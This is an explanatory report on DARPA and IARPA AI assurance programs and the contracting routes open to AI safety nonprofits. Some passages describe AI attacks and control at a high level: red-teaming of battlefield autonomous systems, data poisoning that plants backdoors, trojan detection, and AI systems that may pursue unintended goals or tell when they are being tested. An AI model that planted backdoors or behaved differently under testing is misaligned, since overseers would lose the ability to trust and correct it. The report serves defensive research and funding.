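Suppose the network gives the first picture a 90 percent chance of being a 3 and a 10 percent chance of being an 8, and the second an 80 percent chance of being a 5 and a 20 percent chance of being a 6. Of the possible pairs, only 3 and 5 add up to 8, so the probability that the total is 8 is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. The training data contain pairs of pictures and their correct totals, but no labels for the separate digits. When the system gives the correct total too low a probability, the software works back through the addition rule to calculate how to adjust the network's reading of each picture. These adjustments teach the network to recognize digits.

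The resulting proof shows that 3 and 5 make 8, but not that the first picture is a 3. One of the uses Grosof proposes is a "kill web", a network that links sensors, commanders and weapons, where the same limitation would matter much more. His example of a built-in safeguard is a rule against attacking a target that is too close to a school bus. Software could prove that a planned strike obeys this rule, but if the camera has mistaken the bus for a truck, the strike could hit the bus even though the proof is valid.

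DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) includes a prospective bidder's argument that reasoning from probabilities can guarantee something only if the learned part of the system supplies accurate ones. The bidder also asked how likely it had to be that terrorists were using a school before a school bus could be inside the target area. DARPA replied that it wanted systems to give probabilities along with information about how far to trust them, such as upper and lower limits. That information would at least show a commander when the system was unsure, but it doesn't answer the question about the bus. No proof can settle that question, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before there is a rule to check.

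Speed is the other technical obstacle. If a system reasons about 600 statements, each of which may be true or false, there are 2^600 possible combinations, more than 10^180. No computer could store a probability for each. But if the statements fall into 60 groups of ten, and the groups do not affect one another, each group has 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, and the system needs only 60 × 1,024 = 61,440 probabilities. Another bidder objected that engineers often don't know how the statements group together. DARPA agreed that finding the groups would be one of the program's technical challenges, but said a system does not have to know them in advance.

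Grosof's briefing sets these targets for the teams that develop the new methods:

| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of outputs | Fully verifiable, with no more errors than the best existing system | Same |
| Methods closely combined | At least one kind of machine learning and one of reasoning | At least two kinds of machine learning and one of reasoning |
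| Computing time | Must not grow exponentially when the system answers | Must not grow exponentially in answering or training |
| Reliability on combined tasks | Better than the best existing system | Same |
| Training data needed | Not measured | Less than for the best existing system |

Explanations must also be short enough to read, with no step expanding into more than about ten others. A team that met all of these targets on a hard task would refute the common assumption that a system has to lose performance to become explainable. However, the significance of a result depends heavily on the task, and the teams propose their own. An independent group checks their results and helps identify the best existing system for comparison, but this is a weaker check than TrojAI's hidden test sets. The group does write the scenarios for two competitions, called hackathons, in which each team can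 use the tools that all the others have built, but hackathon performance is only part of one of the program's six measures.

DARPA issued the call for proposals for CLARA on February 10, 2026. In an amendment, DARPA (2026) extended the deadline to April 17 and added instructions for FFRDCs and UARCs. Universities can also take part. DARPA planned to make awards on June 16 and start the program on June 22. On that schedule, CLARA will end in June 2028. DARPA's web page for CLARA lists no performers.

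Some of the terms would suit an independent nonprofit. DARPA expects teams to release their software and algorithms as open source, strongly prefers that they work with public data, and asked for only one page of technical content at the first stage. But it pays each team at most $2 million over the two years, which must also cover computing. Large language models are within the program's scope, though DARPA will not supply them or arrange access to them. Most teams will therefore probably work with small models, and even a complete success would not show whether the method could handle the largest ones.

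SRI, the contract research nonprofit that led one of the TrojAI teams, also has $5.4 million in funding under ANSR, SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* reports. ANSR is a DARPA program that predates CLARA and also combined learning with symbolic reasoning. Under ANSR's standard of trust, which is broader than CLARA's, a system must withstand disturbances and attacks, behave predictably with respect to a specification, and come with evidence of its safety, which can be of several kinds. This standard is easier to apply to a drone or a vehicle, for which engineers may never have a complete proof.

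### SABER: testing systems meant for the battlefield

SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is the most military of DARPA's current assurance programs. Researchers have known since 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can make it fail. According to DARPA's *SABER*, they have shown this mostly in simulations or controlled physical tests, and nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The military therefore doesn't know how vulnerable its systems are. They could be safer than the laboratory results suggest, because an enemy in the field would have less control and information than a researcher, or less safe, because an enemy might combine several kinds of attack.

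DARPA wants to settle this with a red team, a group allowed to act like an adversary to find weaknesses. The team will test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), program manager Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, says he wants the exercises to lead to a permanent testing process across the Department of Defense. A permanent process is more useful than a single round of tests because a system can become vulnerable when its software changes or someone invents a new attack.

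DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 as a single 24-month phase. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in early February 2026 and that Lockheed Martin won one for $4.7 million the same month. Both known performers are defense companies, not nonprofits, though more contracts may follow.

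DARPA's public descriptions of SABER include no promise of open software or published results, unlike its documents on AIQ and CLARA. This is understandable, because a list of weaknesses in a military vehicle would help anyone planning to attack it, but it limits what people outside the military can learn. A safety nonprofit that tests AI models would like to know how well laboratory attacks predict failures in the field, and SABER may produce some of the best evidence on this without making it public.

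### IARPA turns to near-term tools

IARPA has changed direction since 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, reorganized her office under the name "ODNI 2.0" and planned to shrink it by nearly half. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganization, she told IARPA to invest in "actionable solutions" to near-term problems in the intelligence agencies, rather than long-term concepts that might turn out not to matter to them.

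IARPA's first programs under its new framework, the Emerging Technology Accelerator, fit that instruction. They are the five applied programs that Smith described, which IARPA (2026) released on April 29: ARCADE for circuit design, COSMIC for satellite imagery, DECIPHER for coded language, LocUS for locating videos and MOVES for assessing neurological conditions. None of them concerns AI assurance, so none is a successor to TrojAI or BENGAL. An AI agent that answers intelligence questions, as in COSMIC, could have the weaknesses that BENGAL was about, and the developers will presumably have to show that their tools work. But in TrojAI, IARPA paid several teams to find out how to check such products, which is different from checking one product before delivery.

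TrojAI would have been hard to justify under Gabbard's instruction. Its researchers found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, so the program was preparing for a problem that had not yet occurred. Much alignment research would be similarly hard to justify, because it concerns models more capable than those now in use.

Nonprofits can still take part in the new programs, since a project can qualify for IARPA's prototype agreements by giving a nonprofit research institution a significant role. But a safety group that joined one of these five projects would help build a tool for circuit designers or intelligence analysts. DARPA is now more promising than IARPA for work on assurance itself.

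## How does AI Forge work, and can an independent nonprofit take part?

AI Forge is the DARPA program closest to what AI safety researchers already study, but only US universities and military academies can lead its projects. An independent nonprofit would have to join a university's team, and it is not entirely clear from the published rules whether that is allowed.

DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The White House had called for such a program in its AI Action Plan. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, which it did not name, and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA published the list on June 1.

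According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to these challenges, private industry neglects them because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is truer of some challenges than others. An AI company has its own reasons to find out why a coding agent went wrong after six hours of work, but less reason to make its models meet military certification standards. DARPA hopes that university projects will make the research less risky, so that companies will invest in it. According to its web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program also rests on the hypothesis that such research will lead industry and federal agencies to adopt AI faster.

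### The research challenges

One interpretability challenge is to find the causes of a model's decisions. Many current methods show only that a feature inside the model was active when it made a decision. Suppose a model advises whether to close a road, and an internal signal rises whenever it recommends closure. The signal may cause the recommendation or only accompany it. To find out, a researcher can run the model on a report of a flooded road, replace the signal with the value it had for a dry road, and leave everything else unchanged. If the recommendation changes, the signal helped cause the original one.

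The result is harder to interpret if the recommendation stays the same after a signal is removed. The signal may still normally matter, because a model can have several internal routes to the same answer. DARPA wants causal methods that work outside the laboratory and let operators explain what a model has done and predict what it will do under stress.

Another interpretability challenge is to find out why a model failed after a long series of actions, without seeing inside it. Suppose an AI agent takes 40 steps to arrange a delivery, and the delivery fails. An investigator could change what happened at each step in turn and let the agent continue from there to see if it still fails. The agent's choices vary from run to run, so each change might need 20 repeats, or 800 runs in all. If the failure came from two mistakes that were harmless separately, testing every pair of steps would take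 15,600 runs (780 pairs, 20 times each). DARPA is looking for better ways to isolate such causes, and for tools that keep a verifiable record of what the agent did. This work would suit a small outside group because it doesn't require access to a company's model weights.

DARPA also wants ways to evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than the people checking it. Safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. One approach is to use other AI systems as judges, but the judges need testing too. An evaluator could plant errors in sound papers and count how many a judge finds. But as with TrojAI's planted trojans, a good score would not show that the judge can find the errors AI systems make on their own when they do scientific work.

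The robustness thrust includes a challenge to train models so that poisoned data does little harm, which addresses trojans at an earlier stage than TrojAI did. Nobody can check everything in a training set drawn from the internet, and DARPA warns that a small, constant number of manipulated files can create a backdoor. One of its suggestions is a provable limit on how much any part of the data can influence the model.

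Voting is a simple way to get such a limit. Suppose a developer divides the training files among 101 groups, trains a separate model on each group, and has the models vote on whether an image shows a stop sign. Each poisoned file can corrupt only one model. If the vote is 80 to 21, ten poisoned files changed at most ten votes, so the majority would have been the same without them. The guarantee holds, but the method is a poor fit for large language models because a developer would have to train about a hundred of them, each on about a hundredth of the data.

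Another robustness challenge concerns continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. An enemy could feed it misleading data over months. Even without an enemy, tests done before release are less informative about a system that keeps changing. DARPA takes the position that the operational benefits outweigh these risks, so it asks applicants to make continual learning secure, not to examine whether the military should use it. Some safety researchers would want to leave that question open.

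The control thrust is the closest to alignment research. DARPA defines control as techniques for building AI systems that reliably carry out human intent, which is broader than the definition safety researchers use. The thrust's five challenges range from building and testing a system to containing and correcting it in use. Some of this work addresses systems that may have acquired goals their operators did not intend, or that may be able to tell when they are being tested.

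DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so a nonprofit that spends that long building a partnership around one challenge could find that DARPA has dropped it. The second list has nine challenges in four thrusts, according to the forum's front page in late November, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, by GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website. The fourth thrust, AI assurance, includes evaluating scientific work beyond human expertise and adds a challenge on whether trust in a system is still justified as conditions change. Control now includes AI that does research and development by itself. None of the nine titles mentions poisoned training data or continual learning, though a challenge on keeping AI secure through "compromise and disruption" might cover both.

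### From abstract to demonstration

According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, a university first joins the AI Forge forum, which doesn't require an existing federal contract. Riverside Research, a contract research nonprofit, administers the program. It calls itself a "national security nonprofit". In August 2026, it announced a partnership on navigation for autonomous vehicles when an enemy jams GPS (Riverside Research, 2026).

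GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the rest of the process. Riverside posts the call for proposals to the forum's members. A university replies with an abstract of up to five pages on a single challenge, along with budget estimates, CVs and a letter of endorsement from its administration. Riverside sends the abstracts to the program's Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day, where the project's principal investigator or a co-investigator presents the idea in person or online. The council picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university. The team then has 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council.

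Riverside therefore handles the paperwork and contracts but does not choose the projects. The sponsors listed on the site include the three founding agencies, IARPA, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command. Companies may have some influence too. DARPA told universities in its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), that it would share their replies with representatives of AI companies once those companies joined the forum.

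Twelve months is short for research that DARPA calls foundational. TrojAI's teams had several years. In a year, a university team might show that it can trace the causes of one kind of decision in one large model, but it is unlikely to produce a general method. Contracting could also take up some of that time. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever completed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection and, if not, what usually prevented it.

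DARPA received nearly 130 replies to that request, and GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions in late August 2026. They range from Harvard and MIT to Central Connecticut State University, but do not include Stanford. The first call had closed by then, but GovSignals counted no active projects or published results. In late November, its front page listed no awards and still gave October 23 as the date for the next schedule. DARPA's page listed no winners or company partners as of late October. The program has therefore not yet shown that its process can produce useful safety research.

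### Money, people and publication

In June, DARPA said it expected to fund several projects a year, at $750,000 to "$3M or higher" each. The first call then capped each budget at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. That total excludes cloud computing and access to AI models, which applicants list separately. The cap is therefore more generous than it looks next to CLARA's $2 million over two years, which has to cover computing. For interpretability research on the largest models, computing and access could matter more than the money.

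In October, the Department of War described AI Forge as a $40 million initiative, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission*. That would pay for 26 projects at the first-cycle cap if all of it went to projects. The number may well be lower, since the program also has to pay for administration and perhaps computing.

Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle. If several arrive, Riverside's rules let it evaluate only the first that meets the requirements, so professors at a large university have to agree on one abstract or race to submit first. A university that isn't selected can try again in a later cycle, and DARPA expects a new call about every six months.

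The principal investigator must spend at least 20 percent of their working time on the project. Both the principal investigator and any co-investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. DARPA originally expected to apply this rule to all key researchers, but the first-cycle rules let someone on an H-1B work visa serve as technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must complete a DARPA form and supply two identity documents, and the team must justify that person's involvement. Approval must come before the pitch stage. Many AI safety groups recruit internationally, so these requirements could delay a joint bid or exclude some of their staff.

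All work must qualify as fundamental research, the kind whose results people ordinarily publish and share. DARPA also wants the software to be free for anyone to reuse. According to GovSignals, the preferred license is Apache 2.0, a common open-source license, but teams may use an equally permissive one with the government's approval. Teams must disclose any earlier intellectual property they bring to a project, and universities must meet basic federal standards for protecting contract information. Most safety nonprofits would welcome the open license, but one that has built tools for attacking AI models might hesitate because the license would let attackers use them too.

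### Where a nonprofit could fit

The first-cycle rules treat different organizations as follows:

| Organization | Can it lead a project? | Can it join one? |
|---|---|---|
| US university or military academy | Yes | Yes |
| Company | No | Yes, with Riverside's approval |
| FFRDC, UARC or national laboratory | No | No |
| Independent nonprofit | No | Probably, with Riverside's approval |

An independent nonprofit can probably receive a subaward, based on the questions and answers that GovSignals published for applicants. The answers allow a university to include "subawards, consultants, or industry partners" if Riverside approves. They expressly exclude FFRDCs, UARCs, national laboratories and federal agencies that are not academic institutions. Independent nonprofits are in neither group, but they seem to fall under the permission because it is general and the exclusions are specific. However,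 another answer describes the whole call as limited to universities and military academies, and Riverside could apply that limit to partners too.

DARPA's June request weakly supports the more generous reading. In it, DARPA asked universities about any agreements with "specialized research organizations" that could help them with large-scale AI research, a description that might fit a safety nonprofit. But the same question also mentioned UARCs, which the first call later barred. A nonprofit would be wise to have its university partner get an answer from Riverside before they write the abstract together.

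The nonprofit would first have to find a university partner. Each institution can submit only one abstract, so the nonprofit has to interest a professor whose proposal could be chosen as the university's submission. Redwood Research, for example, could help with the control challenges, and METR could help with testing AI agents, which both control and assurance require. Teams only have to be "generally final" by the time of the award, so a university could add a partner after submitting its abstract, though this would also need approval.

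DARPA's money would reach the nonprofit through Riverside and then the university. The university's principal investigator would lead the research, and the university would probably have to hold the nonprofit to the program's terms on licensing and foreign staff. The nonprofit's share would come out of the same $1.5 million. A fifth would be $300,000, enough for one or two researchers for the year. A group could not base long-term plans on that, especially since it might not find a place in the next cycle.

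Consulting may be simpler than a federal subaward. A university could hire one or two of the nonprofit's researchers for part of the project, and the nonprofit would probably avoid much of the accounting a subaward requires. The researchers would gain some access to frontier models and to the agencies that want to use the results. But the nonprofit would earn little and would gain little of the experience managing federal money that it would need to lead a bid in another program.

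## Under what agreements can a nonprofit be paid?

AI Forge could pay an independent nonprofit only through a university, but other defense programs can pay one directly. The type of agreement determines what the nonprofit has to deliver, who owns the results, and whether the nonprofit must find part of the money itself.

A nonprofit has the fewest obligations under a grant. The government supports research that serves a public purpose, and the nonprofit must make an honest effort, report its progress, and account for its spending, but it doesn't have to produce a particular result. A cooperative agreement is similar, except that the agency expects what the Code of Federal Regulations calls "substantial involvement" in the work, so its staff may help steer the research. A nonprofit that spends $1 million or more of federal award money in a year must also have an outside audit of how it handles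 that money.

Under a procurement contract, the government buys research, software or a service for its own use, and the nonprofit must deliver what the contract specifies. These contracts are governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which is very long. Large contracts may also come under the cost accounting standards, which prescribe how a contractor divides its costs between government work and everything else. An AI safety nonprofit with twenty staff usually has no one who has read these rules.

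Under all three agreements, a nonprofit can normally keep the patent on anything it invents. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives it that right and gives the government a free license to use the invention. The government also gets broad rights to use the data and software it has paid for.

An other transaction is a legally binding federal agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement, so most of the rules for those don't apply to it. NASA received the first authority to make such agreements in 1958. Congress extended it to DARPA for research in 1989 and for prototypes in 1993, according to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023). The aim was to attract companies unwilling to follow the ordinary rules. For the first prototype agreement, DARPA wrote a two-page description of a drone that could reach 60,000 feet, stay up for 24 hours and cost no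 more than $10 million, and left the design to the bidders.

A nonprofit can also be paid indirectly, through a subaward or a contracting consortium. In a subaward, the organization that holds the federal agreement pays another to do part of the work. A contracting consortium is a standing group of companies, universities and nonprofits whose members compete for projects under one umbrella agreement. Some agencies also offer prizes for solving a problem.

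| Agreement | What the government gets | Who owns the results | Cost sharing | Typical recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Research and reports | Nonprofit, with a license for the government | Usually none | Universities, research nonprofits |
| Cooperative agreement | The same, with agency staff involved | Same as a grant | Usually none | Universities, research nonprofits |
| Procurement contract | The work it ordered | Nonprofit usually keeps patents; government gets broad rights to data | Usually none | Defense companies, contract research nonprofits |
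| Research other transaction | Research, often with civilian uses too | Negotiable | Half, where practicable | Companies and their partners |
| Prototype other transaction | A proof of concept or working prototype | Negotiable | None if a nonprofit research institution does a significant part | Companies, consortia |
| Subaward | Part of the lead organization's work | Depends on the lead's agreement | Depends on the lead's agreement | Small or specialized groups |
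| Consortium project | Usually a prototype | Negotiable within the umbrella agreement | Same as a prototype agreement | Companies, universities, nonprofits |
| Prize | A winning entry | Depends on the contest rules | Entrants pay their own costs | Anyone the rules admit |

One call for proposals can offer several of these agreements. DARPA offered procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions, but no grants, for AIQ, its program on guaranteeing AI performance. It reserved the right to choose among them, so a nonprofit that wanted an other transaction could have had to negotiate a contract instead.

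Every team in AIQ, whatever its agreement, had to budget for seven three-day trips and for hosting at least one three-day meeting of 40 people, and to expect monthly calls and site visits. Each award would also include terms on sharing information with the other teams. Other duties depended on the type of agreement. DARPA assesses a project's senior staff for undue foreign influence before awarding a grant or cooperative agreement, and a procurement contract comes with federal rules on pricing.

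### Research agreements under section 4021

Section 4021 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lets the department fund basic, applied and advanced research through other transactions. To the extent the Secretary of Defense considers practicable, the government's share should not exceed what the other parties contribute. Under that limit, the department would pay at most $750,000 of a $1.5 million project.

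Sharing the cost may be reasonable for a company that expects to sell the technology afterward, but a safety nonprofit that plans to give its software away will never earn the money back. The Department of Defense's guide lets officials adjust the split after considering the partner's resources, any unusual risks and the balance of military and commercial value. A small charity could therefore ask to contribute less, or nothing, but the law doesn't entitle it to that.

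Technology investment agreements, a common form of research agreement, are even less suitable. According to the Department of Defense's *An Assessment of Cost-Sharing in Other Transactions Agreements For Prototype Projects* (2017), they are open only to companies and to nonprofits that already have a tentative agreement with a company. Recipients may not earn a fee and normally pay half the cost. For a nonprofit working alone, an agreement under section 4021 is usually worse than a cooperative agreement, and often worse than a prototype agreement.

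### Prototype agreements under section 4022

Section 4022 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, requires a project to be "directly relevant" to making the department's personnel more effective or to improving equipment and systems that the forces use or plan to get. The project must also be a prototype, which can be a proof of concept, a model or a process as well as hardware.

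If the department uses language models, software that checks them for trojans would probably pass both tests. A theoretical paper on why future models might deceive their developers would probably fail both tests and would be a better candidate for a grant.

The project must then meet at least one of four conditions in subsection (d):

- A. A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
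- B. All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- C. At least a third of the total cost comes from outside the federal government.
- D. A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Suppose a project costs $1.5 million. If it qualifies only under condition C, someone outside the federal government has to supply at least $500,000, and the department can pay up to $1 million. If it qualifies under condition A, the department can pay the whole $1.5 million.

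The one-third in condition C is a share of the project's total cost. A group that wants $1.5 million from the department under this condition has to contribute $750,000 of its own, for a total project cost of $2.25 million.

A foundation's donation can count toward the outside share, but money from the National Science Foundation can't, because it is also federal. Labor, materials and equipment can count as well as cash, according to the Department of Defense's 2017 assessment. At the assessment's rough figure of $200,000 a year per employee, two and a half researchers on a donor's payroll for a year would cover the $500,000.

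Money the nonprofit spent before negotiations began does not count. If it spent $400,000 last year building a set of tests for AI agents, none of that counts, even if the whole project depends on those tests. Costs incurred between the start of negotiations and the start of the agreement can count only if the responsible official finds in writing that the nonprofit incurred them in anticipation of the agreement and was right not to wait.

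Condition D is a poor thing to rely on. The assessment found only one award on grounds of exceptional circumstances in four fiscal years.

### Does a small safety charity qualify?

Condition A did not always mention nonprofits. In the 2017 assessment, the department told Congress that cost sharing was a poor fit for nonprofits, because they rarely have a way to recover their contribution and can't use federal money for it. It recommended adding "nonprofit entity" to the condition. Congress amended the law that December but used the term "nonprofit research institution", which section 4022 does not define.

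The nearest definition is in the department's rules for technology investment agreements, which define "nonprofit organization", without the word "research". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonprofit organization* requires an organization to operate mainly for scientific, educational, service or similar purposes in the public interest, not be organized mainly for profit, and put any surplus back into its own operations. The definition doesn't set a minimum size or require a laboratory or a history of government work.

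A charity like METR or Redwood Research would easily fit that definition, and it does research. The definition comes from another set of rules and isn't binding under section 4022, but an official applying that section would have little reason to deny that such a charity is a nonprofit research institution. A group that mainly lobbies or trains people would have a weaker case.

Such a charity probably doesn't need to win that argument, because it can also qualify as a nontraditional defense contractor. This requires only that it held no defense contract subject to full coverage under the cost accounting standards in the year before the call. As of the department's 2023 guide, full coverage began at $50 million of covered awards. A charity that has never had a defense contract qualifies automatically, and the 2017 assessment confirms that nonprofits are eligible.

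The word "nonprofit" in condition A therefore matters more to large contract research nonprofits. According to the assessment, $50 million would support about 250 employees, so a larger institute that does a lot of defense work could lose its nontraditional status. Before the amendment, it could then have had to share costs. A for-profit company of the same size doing the same research could count as a small business and avoid this.

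The requirement to take part "to a significant extent" is harder to meet when the nonprofit is a junior partner. Under the guide, the official who signs the agreement should look at the whole project and consider, for example, whether the nonprofit supplies a key new technology, does a large part of the work, or makes the project much cheaper or faster. The official may not use a fixed percentage. A charity with $150,000 of work in a $1.5 million project could qualify if its tests were essential to the result, but should not qualify if it were paid the same sum to attend meetings.

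This gives a small nonprofit some bargaining power. A large defense company that would otherwise have to contribute $500,000 can save the whole amount by bringing in a partner that meets condition A. But the nonprofit competes for that role with every small software firm that also qualifies, and the company might value the nonprofit's legal status more than its research. It would be sensible for the nonprofit to agree on the work, the budget and the right to publish before letting the company name it in a proposal.

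IARPA's new accelerator uses conditions A to C as well, Smith reports, so a charity that qualifies at DARPA should usually qualify there too.

### What is negotiable

Recipients of other transactions can negotiate terms that a standard contract would largely fix. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) gives rights to inventions and data as examples. This could help a group that measures what AI models can do, because its tests lose their value once the questions are public and developers can train on them. The group might agree to release its software and results but keep the questions private, letting the government use them only for its own evaluations.

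The payment schedule is also negotiable. Some agreements reimburse costs, while others pay a fixed price at agreed milestones. Suppose a $1.5 million project lasts 15 months and pays $300,000 for a milestone every three months. If spending is even, the nonprofit has to find $300,000 for salaries and computing before the first payment arrives, and more if it reaches the milestone late. A small charity may not be able to borrow against the contract as a company can. Section 4021 lifts the usual ban on advance federal payments, so the nonprofit can ask for some of the money at the start.

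A milestone should also describe something the researchers can control. "Test the detector on 200 models and report the scores" is safer than "detect 90 percent of trojans", because under the second the nonprofit could run a careful experiment and still not be paid if the results were disappointing.

A nonprofit can also negotiate publication terms, within limits set by secrecy and export rules. AIQ's open policy on fundamental research applied to every type of agreement, so a nonprofit would not have needed an other transaction to publish.

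These freedoms have drawbacks. The department's guide tells officials not to simply copy old agreements, so a nonprofit can't count on familiar terms and will probably want a lawyer who knows the field. Asking to keep a lot of rights can also hurt a bid. DARPA announced it would consider whether the rights a bidder proposed to keep would make it harder for the government to use the technology. A nonprofit that planned to release everything openly would have had an advantage in AIQ, since DARPA wanted open software.

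Other terms are fixed by law. Department officials can't waive the conditions in section 4022 by agreement, and they must use competition as far as practicable. The Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024), a proposed rule, notes that laws on federal spending and property generally apply because they don't depend on the type of agreement. So do the ethics rules for procurement, which can bar a recipient from paying certain former officials for a year after they worked on an award.

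Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, inspect the records of everyone involved. This can include a charity with a $200,000 subaward under a $6 million agreement. However, the clause doesn't apply to an organization that made no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, so a newcomer would usually be exempt.

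Nonprofits must also disclose the department's funding. Section 4027 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires anyone who uses the department's money for research, including a nonprofit funded by DARPA, to state the dollar amount in any public document about the work, unless the Secretary waives the rule. The only general exception in the law's text is for documents shorter than 280 characters.

### Follow-on production

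A prototype agreement can lead to a production agreement without another competition only if the department chose the participants competitively and they completed the prototype successfully. Under the guide, a project is successful if it met its main technical goals, met the agreed measures of success, or produced an unexpectedly good result that justifies production.

For a company, follow-on production may be the most valuable part of section 4022, because winning a prototype agreement can lead to a much larger sale. The guide describes a prototype agreement for software that scheduled aerial refueling, which replaced a handwritten whiteboard and saved about $200,000 of fuel a day. The Air Force then made a production agreement to extend the method and the software licenses to other teams.

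A research nonprofit usually has nothing comparable to sell. If it has released its detector under an open license, the department can install copies for free. The main exception would be a group willing to keep running a service. In 2024, Congress defined follow-on work to include sustaining the results of a prototype, so a nonprofit that built a system for testing military models might win an agreement to maintain it for years. That would provide steady income but make the group a regular defense supplier.

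Section 4022 also allows the department to provide a prototype to another contractor as government equipment. A safety group that cares who uses its tools should settle in the agreement whether the department may do this, though it could do little about a tool it had already made public.

### Subawards, consortia and prizes

A subaward is often the easiest way for a nonprofit to get its first federal money, because the lead organization deals with the agency, manages the whole budget and passes on the terms that apply, as a university would in AI Forge. But the nonprofit then depends on the lead for its share of the money and for much of its information about what the agency wants.

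The lead organization and its partner can be under different restrictions. In its AIQ call, DARPA allowed the lead's research to be non-fundamental while a partner's was fundamental, or the reverse, and made the lead responsible for explaining the difference in the proposal. A nonprofit partner that wants to publish should make sure the lead includes this explanation.

Joining a consortium gives a nonprofit the right to compete for projects, but no money, and members usually pay a fee. The government signs an umbrella agreement with the organization that manages the consortium and sends it a description of a problem. Members submit proposals, the government picks one, and the manager makes an agreement with the winner and handles the payments. Membership gives a small group notice of opportunities and some help with paperwork. It may still not be worth the fee for a group interested only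 in AI assurance if most of the consortium's projects concern something else.

A prize requires the least paperwork. Section 4025 of Title 10 allows contests for research and prototypes with possible military uses, and the government pays the winner for a result it can already see. But entrants bear the cost and the risk. A group that spends $150,000 on an entry with a one in ten chance of winning $1 million loses $50,000 on average and has a 90% chance of losing the full amount. Prizes are therefore better suited to work that a nonprofit would have done anyway.

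A nonprofit cannot lead a project under Small Business Innovation Research or Small Business Technology Transfer, two well-known federal programs for small organizations. Both require the lead to be a small business, and the Small Business Administration's definition of a business requires it to be organized for profit. A nonprofit can still work for a company that wins an award. The technology transfer program requires the company to work with a research institution, which can be a nonprofit.

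### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has been pushing its staff to use other transactions more often. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them a default way to buy software through the department's software acquisition process, according to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*. The order did not require DARPA to fund research this way. In April the department told the Army to use other transactions more, and in August it updated the rules on who can approve them, according to *OTC Policies and Guidance*, a list kept by ARPA-H, the federal agency for high-risk health research.

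The defense act for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025, made ordinary procurement contracts easier for newcomers. The law firm Haynes Boone considers section 1826 the biggest change. It exempts nontraditional defense contractors from several federal requirements on costs and pricing. PilieroMazza, another law firm, expects many contractors to qualify. A charity offered a procurement contract instead of an other transaction should therefore face fewer of these requirements than before.

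The act also raised the threshold for the cost accounting standards, Nextgov reported. Since nontraditional status depends on those standards, some larger nonprofits might regain it. The Senate had also wanted to create a new way to qualify, based on a company's research and bidding costs, but the final act left it out, according to Washington Technology's *Expanded ‘non-traditional’ contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025). The omission doesn't affect small charities, because they already qualify.

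The 2025 act did not change the four conditions for prototype agreements. It only corrected the spelling of "Undersecretary" in section 4022, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, updated in September 2026. Congress may soon change the law, since the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, a draft of the next defense act, contains a section amending other transaction authority.

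### Who gets the money?

The growth of other transactions has made defense spending harder to follow. Federal News Network's *Growth of OTAs, corresponding myths gave DoD plenty of reason to update* cites an estimate by HigherGov, a market intelligence company, that the Defense Department had more than 1,200 active agreements worth over $23.6 billion in 2023. When one of these agreements goes to a consortium, a list of direct recipients may show only the consortium's manager.

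Such a list can be misleading. According to the 2017 assessment, nonprofits received over 55 percent of the money for prototype agreements in fiscal 2016, but most of it went to nonprofits that manage consortia and pass the money on. Few of the direct recipients were scientific research organizations, universities or trade associations.

Congress has tried several times to get better records. In 2021 it told the department to find a way to identify the organizations working on individual projects. In December 2024 it ordered a process for tracking awards to small businesses and nontraditional contractors, including awards through consortia. That order doesn't list nonprofit research institutions as a separate group, so even complete data might not show how much they receive. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, also set out to examine the department's efforts to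 make consortium members more visible, according to a Department of Defense presentation (2024).

Supporters of these agreements answer that additional rules would drive away the companies the agreements were meant to attract. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) argues that any direction beyond the statutes should be limited to guidance. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, wrote the paper to support the department's reforms, so it is not neutral. But the concern is reasonable, and Congress partly shares it, since its 2024 order requires the department to keep the reporting burden low for small businesses and nontraditional contractors.

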